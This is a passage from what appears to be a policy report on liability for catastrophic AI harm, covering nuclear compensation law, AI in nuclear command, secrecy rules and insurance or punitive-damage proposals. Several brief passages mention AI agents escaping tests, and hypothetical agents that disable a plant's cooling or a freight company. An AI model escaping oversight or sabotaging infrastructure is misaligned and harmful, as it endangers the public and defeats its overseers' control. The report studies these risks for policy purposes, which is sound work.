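Liability is strict, and a rule called channelling places all of it on the operator, even if another company's defective valve started the accident. The operator must hold insurance or other security to pay claims, and in exchange most countries cap what it owes. Victims have a limited time to sue. One court hears all the claims, which stops people in different places from racing for the same limited fund. If the operator's cover runs out, the state may pay part of the rest.

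Channelling also makes insurance easier to find. Without it, the reactor's designer, its builder and every parts supplier would need separate cover for the same accident, and insurers would have to commit money to each policy.

Much of western Europe, including Britain, belongs to the Paris Convention of 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has members in eastern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. The United States belongs to neither and relies on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

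| | Paris, as amended | Vienna, as amended | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom victims can sue | The operator | The operator | Anyone who may be liable, but the operator's cover pays |
| Amount | At least €700 million | At least about $400 million | Up to about $16.3 billion per accident |
| Time limit | 30 years for death and injury, 10 for other loss | The same | After a severe release, three years from discovering the harm and its cause |
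| Court | In the country of the accident | The same | The federal court for the district |
| State backing | €800 million from governments | The state makes up any shortfall below the limit | Whatever Congress approves |

Tran divides European compensation into three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. The second and third layers are set up by a companion treaty that some members of the Paris Convention have not joined.

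American law imposes strict liability indirectly. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes a release as extraordinary, operators must waive most of their defences, including lack of fault. The NRC did not class the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as extraordinary.

Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, a court must reject a victim's claim against a supplier. Price-Anderson allows the claim but extends the operator's cover to anyone else who may be liable, so the money comes from the same fund. The difference matters to companies, though victims may hardly notice it. In March 2026 Japan agreed to help pay for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The talks then stalled over whether Japanese lenders might be liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials told the lenders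 they would not be liable, but by July had not put that promise into legal form.

Under Japan's channelling rule, victims of the 2011 Fukushima disaster could claim only from the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). Japanese victims therefore sued General Electric, which had designed the reactors, in Massachusetts. In *Imamura v. General Electric* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, reasoning that Japan offered them an adequate remedy because TEPCO was paying compensation.

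### What Price-Anderson would pay

Each American plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The scheme covers 95 reactors, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, of which 94 are working and one is a closed unit in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) works out the total:

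$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = $15.5 billion

A 5 per cent surcharge, payable if the money looks likely to run short, raises each contribution to $165.9 million and the total to $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about anything beyond that. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take seven annual payments.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, and owners must now carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for damage on their own site.

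The Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, over five times the Price-Anderson total. Three reactors released radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of contributions. That would cover only a little over half of the damage.

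Small reactors have much less cover because those under 100 megawatts are outside the shared layer. Under the rules in force in February 2025, a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. Total liability would be capped at $560 million, and the federal government would pay the difference between the insurance and the cap.

### When an AI model gives bad advice

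Suppose a software company sells a nuclear plant an AI model that monitors vibration in its cooling pumps. The model predicts that a worn pump can run safely for another six months, and the operator's engineers agree. The pump fails, its backup fails too, and the plant releases enough radioactive material to force a nearby town to evacuate, costing the residents $2 billion.

In a country that belongs to the Paris or Vienna convention, the residents claim against the operator. They don't need to know that a model was involved or explain its mistake. The arguments about duty and foreseeability that dominate the chatbot suits do not arise. But the residents cannot sue the software company, even if it was careless.

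In the United States, victims could sue both the plant's operator and the software company. If damages came to $2 billion, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the country's reactor operators would split the remaining $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, would owe about $332 million even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The software company would probably pay nothing, because the operator's coverage extends to it. Its own liability insurance wouldn't cover the damages, since ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents.

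Under both conventions, the operator can recover its payments from the supplier only if their contract expressly says so. It can also pursue an individual who intended to cause the damage, but not a programmer who was merely careless. Few AI companies would accept a clause that exposed them to a billion-dollar claim in return for a modest subscription fee. American operators also depend largely on their contracts to recover from suppliers, who commonly ask them to waive such claims. A 2010 Indian law let operators recover from suppliers for defective equipment or substandard services. Foreign reactor makers stayed away, and India replaced the law in December 2025.

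The operator's own losses, such as a wrecked reactor, are a separate matter, governed mostly by contract. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, for failing to pass on a warning after a similar mishap at another plant. The companies settled in 1983 for up to $37 million in discounts on future work. An AI supplier could face a similar claim if it knew its model had given the same bad advice elsewhere but told nobody.

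Channelling covers only civil liability for nuclear damage. A prosecutor could still charge the supplier's managers if they had committed a crime. If the pump burst and killed a worker without releasing radiation, ordinary law would apply.

### When an AI agent attacks the plant

If an AI agent like those that escaped from tests in 2026 got into a plant's control systems and disabled the cooling, the operator would still pay. Sabotage does not excuse the operator under either convention, and the NRC lists theft and sabotage among the causes that Price-Anderson covers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear law as a precedent for holding operators liable when their security is inadequate. Strict liability goes further and makes the operator pay even if its security was excellent.

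The conventions would protect the agent's developer, because they let victims sue only the operator. This rule covers companies with no connection to the plant as well as its suppliers. The operator would have no contract with the developer, so it could recover only from an individual who intended the damage. If nobody did, the developer would owe nothing for the radiation damage. In the United States, the operator's cover includes "any other person who may be liable", whether or not they have a connection to the plant, so the nuclear industry's fund might pay on the developer's behalf. This protection makes sense for a valve maker that supplies nuclear plants, but it is much harder to justify for a developer that took no part in the industry and paid nothing towards its insurance.

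The conventions excuse the operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and Price-Anderson excludes claims arising from an act of war. If an enemy's cyber unit released the agent during a war, the victims would have to rely on their own government, which might then claim against the attacking state.

A peacetime attack by a state's hackers is harder to classify. No court has decided such a case involving a nuclear plant, but the drug company Merck won a comparable dispute over Russia's alleged NotPetya attack of 2017. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action. A nuclear operator would remain liable on that reasoning. The word "hostilities" in the conventions might be read more broadly, but the operator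 would first have to prove who sent the agent.

### AI in nuclear plants today

Most of the AI that nuclear staff use handles documents. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the American fleet after a six-month trial, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Staff ask questions in plain language, and it searches regulations, industry standards and reports of past incidents. A troubleshooting assistant is in development. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 American reactors have had the chance to adopt AI and that most have done so. It adds that the output of the language models from NIVA and a competitor, Nuclearn, goes to humans, and that the models are not used in plant operations.

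Other kinds of AI bear more directly on the reactor's operation. An opinion article, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, says that Constellation uses AI to predict maintenance needs, plan its fuel cycle and monitor core temperatures. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include a Westinghouse tool for arranging fuel in the core and research on running advanced reactors autonomously. Nuclearn gave a talk on AI and 50.59, the rule that determines when a plant may make a change without the NRC's prior approval.

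Even a document assistant could contribute to an accident. If it missed the report of an earlier pump failure, an engineer might conclude that the pump had never failed and keep it running. If a 50.59 assistant wrongly treated a change as minor, the plant might make the change without prior NRC review.

### What regulators require

American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI, and those rules leave the operator responsible for safety. None appears to have adopted detailed binding rules for AI in nuclear plants.

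In 2024 the NRC finished checking its regulations and more than 500 guides against possible uses of AI. It found them generally sufficient, and an NRC page updated in November 2026 repeats that conclusion. AI software that performs a safety function must meet the same quality standards as other safety software. American rules require the makers of safety components to report serious defects to the NRC, but a document assistant would almost certainly not count as a safety component.

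Nuclear Engineering International reports that the review found gaps. The guides on safety software may need additions, and some guides imply that only certified professionals can do certain radiation-safety work that companies may want to give to language models. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering more precise requirements. The word "unregulated" in Fierce Network's title is therefore too strong, although an operator would find little guidance on how to test a language model.

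In Britain, an operator must show in a written safety case that it has made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tested this approach on two proposed uses of AI: reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. Neither model would keep learning once in use. The ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why the proposals could not satisfy existing rules, but it is not a formal regulatory position. It suggests that operators may need extra safeguards until they understand how an AI system can fail. An earlier British trial recommended monitoring systems for gradual changes in behaviour. The ONR also notes that few plants anywhere use AI operationally, particularly to support safety functions.

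The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission worked with the UK and US regulators on a set of principles that lists matters to consider when deploying AI but creates no new duties (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). Two of the Commission's staff, Baskey and Moss (2026), describe how it ranked 30 new technologies to decide which to prepare to license. International regulators and plant operators have also rehearsed a harder case, an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

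### Have insurers made plants safer?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that nuclear insurers act almost as regulators, and proposes a similar system for AI developers. Serious accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on ordinary statistics, so they have to study the plants directly. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to operators. A mutual insurer controlled by the plants' owners covers damage to the plants and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident, also inspects plants and shares lessons from incidents.

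Nuclear plant owners have reason to want the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to be strict, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. At the maximum rate, Constellation would owe about $3.5 billion for one accident at another company's plant.

Trout illustrates INPO's power with the case of a utility that ignored its warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the NRC had already ordered the plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, so INPO was pressing a company already in serious trouble with its regulator.

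Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in 1990. This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and no comparable group of American plants operated without INPO. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors had missed the damage for years.

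Insurance premiums probably do little to make nuclear plants safer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, while a large reactor can sell several hundred million dollars of electricity a year, so a discount would hardly change how an owner runs a plant. There is better evidence that safety improves when plants are inspected by people who would share the cost of an accident, provided that a regulator can also close the plant.

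### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap saves operators from buying the insurance that a very large accident would require. Supporters reply that Price-Anderson guarantees victims prompt payment at little cost to taxpayers. No American accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, so the cap has cost the public nothing yet. Operators still benefit from it because it limits what they would owe if a very large accident happened.

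The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a disaster is. With $16.3 billion available, an accident that caused $90 billion of damage would leave $73.7 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year to each reactor. If it is one in 10,000, the cap is worth $7.4 million. The world has had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which fits the higher probability, though American operators would say their plants are safer than average. Even $7.4 million is only about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. The cap probably matters more to investors for removing the risk of ruin than for this saving, and the industry still considers it a condition for building new reactors.

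Removing the liability cap might not make operators much more careful. Trout argues that a company's liability stops in practice when its money runs out. Japan's experience supports this. TEPCO had unlimited liability but only about ¥120 billion of cover for the plant, and the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company.

But unlimited liability lets victims claim against everything a solvent company owns. Under Price-Anderson, the owner of the damaged plant contributes to the shared layer at the same rate per reactor as every other owner. Unless Congress later made it contribute more, an operator worth tens of billions of dollars could therefore keep most of its other assets after an accident on Fukushima's scale, even if victims remained unpaid.

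## AI in nuclear command and in the spread of nuclear weapons

The compensation schemes for nuclear plants depend on courts, insurers and a government that still work after an accident, and a nuclear war might leave none of them. AI could contribute to a nuclear war by misleading a government that already has nuclear weapons, or by helping someone else build them. Governments' own promises are almost the only limit on the first danger, while criminal and export laws already apply to companies and individuals who help others build the weapons.

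### From sensor to launch

A launch in response to an attack would take five steps. Satellites detect a rocket's heat, and radars later pick up the missile. Officers and software assess whether the signals mean an attack. Commanders then brief the leader on the options, the leader decides, and crews check that the order is genuine before firing. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine close to the coast, so an American president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

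Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already partly automated. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources so that AI can find connections that analysts miss. AI could also recognise faulty sensors, which would be useful because technical faults have caused several false alarms.

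Agahi's main reservation is that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which depends on politics as well as physics. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned a forum in November that fast AI systems could leave leaders less time to deliberate. Faster analysis should give leaders more time, but only if the armed forces don't use the minutes they save to act sooner. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information.

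The main recent commitments deal mostly with the last two steps.

| Step | US–China statement, 2024 | US defence act, 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | No | No | Yes, if early warning counts as part of the command system |
| Warning | No | No | The same |
| Advice | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Launch | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |

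### What governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Neither side can inspect the other's systems, and because the statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, a later leader could abandon it without breaking any law.

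The United States, Britain and France had already made a wider promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" arguably covers warning and advice, which the Lima statement leaves out. This promise, too, is only a political commitment.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section also protects the checks that show an order is genuine. It allows AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode,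 an advocacy group that helped to develop the section.

Section 1638 is enacted law, but its title begins "Sense of Congress", according to ETO AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary in a database of AI laws. American courts generally treat such declarations as opinions that create no enforceable duty, and the section's use of the word "should" also suggests that it creates none. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

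On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The committee vote had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system until states eliminate nuclear weapons. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, according to a United Nations press release, which suggests that many governments were willing to discuss military AI in general but not to support this demand.

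The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands", because the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on disarmament. Every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so it is also hard to argue that it reflects binding custom.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met for four weeks in the spring of 2026 to review the treaty. Earlier drafts of the final document mentioned AI in nuclear command, but InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed this language and that the last draft dropped it. The conference was the third in a row to end without adopting a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* explains that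 the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. The review therefore produced no commitment on AI, and probably would not have done so even without the dispute over Iran.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons. They specifically mentioned early-warning systems, which fills the gap in the table. But all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), and the treaty binds none of them.

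### What a human decision secures

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

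Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop are probably imagining someone like Petrov. But Petrov could compare the satellite alert with the radars, and he knew enough about the satellites to distrust them. If an AI system had combined all the data first and shown him a single assessment of "attack, 97 per cent", he might never have seen that the satellites and radars disagreed, which was one of his best reasons for doubt. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to use in training or testing such a system.

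Even an excellent warning system would give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that it never misses an attack, that it gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 10,000 years there would be about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. If AI cut the false alarms to a tenth, one alarm in 11 would be real. That is a great improvement, but most alarms would still be false, and an officer who had seen far fewer false alarms might trust the system more than he should. During a crisis an attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be real, but a mistaken response is also more likely.

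A promise that a human will decide therefore ensures that a person can refuse to launch, which is valuable, but not that the person has any independent reason to refuse. To provide one, a government would have to keep at least one source of warning separate from the AI system, show officers how uncertain an assessment is, and train them to question it. None of the commitments in the table expressly requires these measures, though the value of AI in early warning probably depends on them. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

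Liability after the event can do little here. The prospect of a lawsuit would not deter a leader who believes that missiles will land in 20 minutes. The 1983 alarm harmed nobody, so nobody could sue, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. Petrov is the only person known to have got into trouble, and his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log. If he had reported an attack and Soviet leaders had launched, the Soviet Union would have been responsible under international law for the act of its forces, but it could not have repaired the damage even if it had survived.

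Governments are largely immune from suits over earlier choices, such as which software to buy and how to test it, and American law shields many of their suppliers. This limits how much the threat of liability could influence those choices. Reviews before an accident are more promising. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to examine how AI could cause a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Such a review could check whether an officer in Petrov's position today would still see the radar data separately.

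### Laws against helping someone build a weapon

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Unlike the General Assembly's resolution on AI, it binds every UN member. States must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts to make or acquire such weapons, outlaw assisting or financing those attempts, and control exports of related materials, equipment and technology.

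The resolution makes no exception for help from software, but it reaches companies only through national law, where the defendant's knowledge or intent again matters. The US Atomic Energy Act forbids people to "knowingly" take part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority. A 1999 US statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. As in the chatbot killings, a developer would probably have that knowledge only if its staff had read the conversation and understood the plan.

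Under US export controls, a company needs a licence before it sends listed technology abroad. "Technology" includes unpublished know-how, so a technical answer on a screen can count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving intent. Separate Energy Department rules require permission to assist many foreign nuclear activities, including civil ones.

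Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, so a chatbot that explains a published textbook to a user abroad is unlikely to break them. A company that trained a model on a reactor maker's confidential manuals and opened it to foreign users could well need a licence. The difficult case is a model that works out something nobody has published, because the exemption would not apply and the developer might not know that the answer existed.

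### Information that is secret from its creation

Most American secrets begin when an official classifies information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act instead defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the material for them, or on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on a literal reading of the Act, a physicist who works out a weapon's design at home has created a secret that she may not freely share.

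The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who or what produces the data. A model's output could therefore qualify, at least on a literal reading, even if the developer trained the model only on public documents. No court appears to have decided the point. Punishing the developer would be harder, because the main offence requires disclosing the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so. Selling general access to a chatbot would not normally meet that test. The case would be much stronger if the government had warned the developer about a particular answer and the model kept giving it.

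Such a warning would be awkward to give because models produce plausible falsehoods, and an official who says that one answer is secret and another is harmless may reveal which is right.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had relied on public sources, interviews with scientists and tours of weapons factories. The government still argued that the article contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to block publication.

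Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November.

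In *United States v. The Progressive*, one judge applied the born-secret rule to a private author who had used no stolen documents, and blocked publication in advance. The decision is weak precedent because the injunction was temporary, no higher court reviewed it, and nobody was convicted. It remains unsettled whether the rule is constitutional when it covers a private person's own work.

The case also fits AI imperfectly. Warren could read the article, but a court asked to restrain a model would have to describe answers it had not yet given. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could at least add a filter. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone could have copied them, and an injunction would be useless, as Warren's was once Hansen's letter was in print.

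### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

Secrecy makes it hard for developers to test their own models. A company can check answers about chemistry against published research, but it has no lawful reference for checking answers about weapon secrets. In safety reports from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that testing its models without classified information or Restricted Data limited what it could conclude about some steps in making a weapon. A thorough private test might also create Restricted Data on a company's ordinary computers.

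Government specialists don't have that problem. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, test a Claude model in a classified setting. Together they then built a filter to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as power plants, medicine or history. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share outside classified systems, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations to test the filter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had sorted about 96 per cent of these conversations correctly and was already running on real traffic. The test results are a limited guide to how well the filter works on real users, because someone seeking a weapon would try to look like a student.

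In October 2024 Biden directed the Energy Department to develop a way to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, including with classified tests. Such tests can show whether a model reveals a secret, but it is harder to judge how much the secret would help. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and after about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They had no nuclear material, which has usually been harder to get than a design. A model that reveals design information could save a hostile group time, but the group would still have to get past the guards, inventories and border checks that Resolution 1540 requires states to maintain.

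## Proposals to change who pays: strict liability, insurance and immunity

A company can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders, and any company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million, which is 1 per cent of the $10 billion it could lose. If a precaution costing $500 million would remove the risk, the world would gain $9.5 billion on balance, but the developer would expect to save $400 million by skipping it.

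The largest developers are much richer. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at $850 billion. For a company worth that much, the same risk would create an expected liability of $8.5 billion, giving shareholders nearly as much reason to want precautions as the public has. Victims would still have trouble collecting, because the company's shares would be worth very little after a trillion-dollar disaster.

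### Strict liability

University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

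In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by comparing the development of the most capable models to blasting with dynamite, an abnormally dangerous activity for which the law already imposes it. Victims would no longer have to prove fault, and companies would have to consider questions that negligence cases usually leave out. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the company omitted a known precaution. It seldom asks whether the company should have funded research into new precautions or built the model at all. A strictly liable company has to consider those questions itself because it pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault.

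Strict liability does little, though, when the defendant cannot pay for the harm it causes. If victims of the $10 billion developer could prove negligence half the time, its expected liability would be $50 million. Strict liability would double that to $100 million, still only 1 per cent of the expected loss. It matters most for harms that a developer can afford to compensate, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

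### Compulsory insurance

Now suppose the law also requires the developer to carry $50 billion of liability insurance. The insurer expects to pay out $500 million, so it must charge at least that much. The developer still risks its own $10 billion, so its total expected cost is $600 million. The $500 million precaution is now worth buying, provided the insurer notices it and cuts the premium.

Insurance creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less reason to reduce its risks, and insurers often fail to notice when it takes less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers that inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research, and of others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic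 accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Those people can't punish the company by switching to another product, as its customers can.

Trout therefore wants an insurance requirement covering only catastrophic risks from a few major developers. Ideally, they would all buy from one specialised insurer that they owned together. He would bar "pure captives", insurers that belong to a single company and so leave the risk with that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but did not fund the research.

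The practical objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and some are withdrawing from AI cover altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If nobody would sell the required cover, the law would in effect ban the activities that needed it.

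Supporters can point to terrorism insurance. American insurers began excluding terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to cover it again and promised to share very large losses. Supporters can also point to nuclear insurers, who started without an accident record and relied on engineering studies. But engineers could list the main ways a reactor might fail and estimate how much radioactive material it held, and nobody can do the same for a new AI model. After almost 70 years, private insurers provide $500 million of cover for each American nuclear site, a hundredth of the amount in the example.

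### A pooled fund on the nuclear model

In his earlier paper on nuclear liability, Trout proposes a special rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. As in nuclear law, channelling liability to one party would make the insurance easier to find. Trout chooses the developer because he thinks it can usually prevent a catastrophe most cheaply, especially when the model acts with little supervision. The weakness is that a deployer who recklessly switched off the safeguards would owe the victims nothing.

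Caps are usually criticised for making companies careless, but Trout argues that a cap set well above a company's wealth and backed by compulsory insurance increases what the company has at stake. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful. With a fully insured cap of $200 billion, the $10 billion developer would pay a premium of at least $2 billion for its 1 per cent risk, 20 times its expected liability under strict liability alone. But Trout's argument fails for the richest companies, because the same cap would reduce the expected liability of an $850 billion company that also had a 1 per cent risk from $8.5 billion to $2 billion.

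It is also unclear who would supply $200 billion. Five developers worth $10 billion each could raise at most $50 billion between them, and doing so would bankrupt them. Investors or the government would have to supply the rest.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's answer to the second weakness is to charge companies for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that came close to being a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk:

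punitive damages = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of a compensable case

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss, such as an agent that escapes a test and disables a freight company before engineers stop it. The formula divides the expected harm by the chance of a near miss, which gives $10 million ÷ 0.001 = $10 billion. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $10 billion expects to pay $10 million, which equals the expected harm that no court could otherwise make it pay for.

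An award of that size would take everything the $10 billion developer owns. The developer's own 1 per cent risk is much greater and leaves $9.9 billion of expected harm uncompensated. If it had a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the formula would set punitive damages at $99 billion. It could pay only a tenth of that, so the threat would add only $1 billion to its expected costs. The remedy for judgment-proof companies therefore works fully only on companies that can pay the punitive damages. Weil's wider plan would address this by requiring liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Legislators would have to allow such insurance to cover punitive damages, which California and New York forbid.

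The award also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Lowering the estimate from one in a million to one in 10 million cuts the damages from $10 billion to $1 billion, and jurors would have little basis for choosing between experts who gave those two figures. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a developer might decide good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. He also doubts that the awards would be constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. If the freight company lost $5 million, an award of $10 billion would be 2,000 times the compensation.

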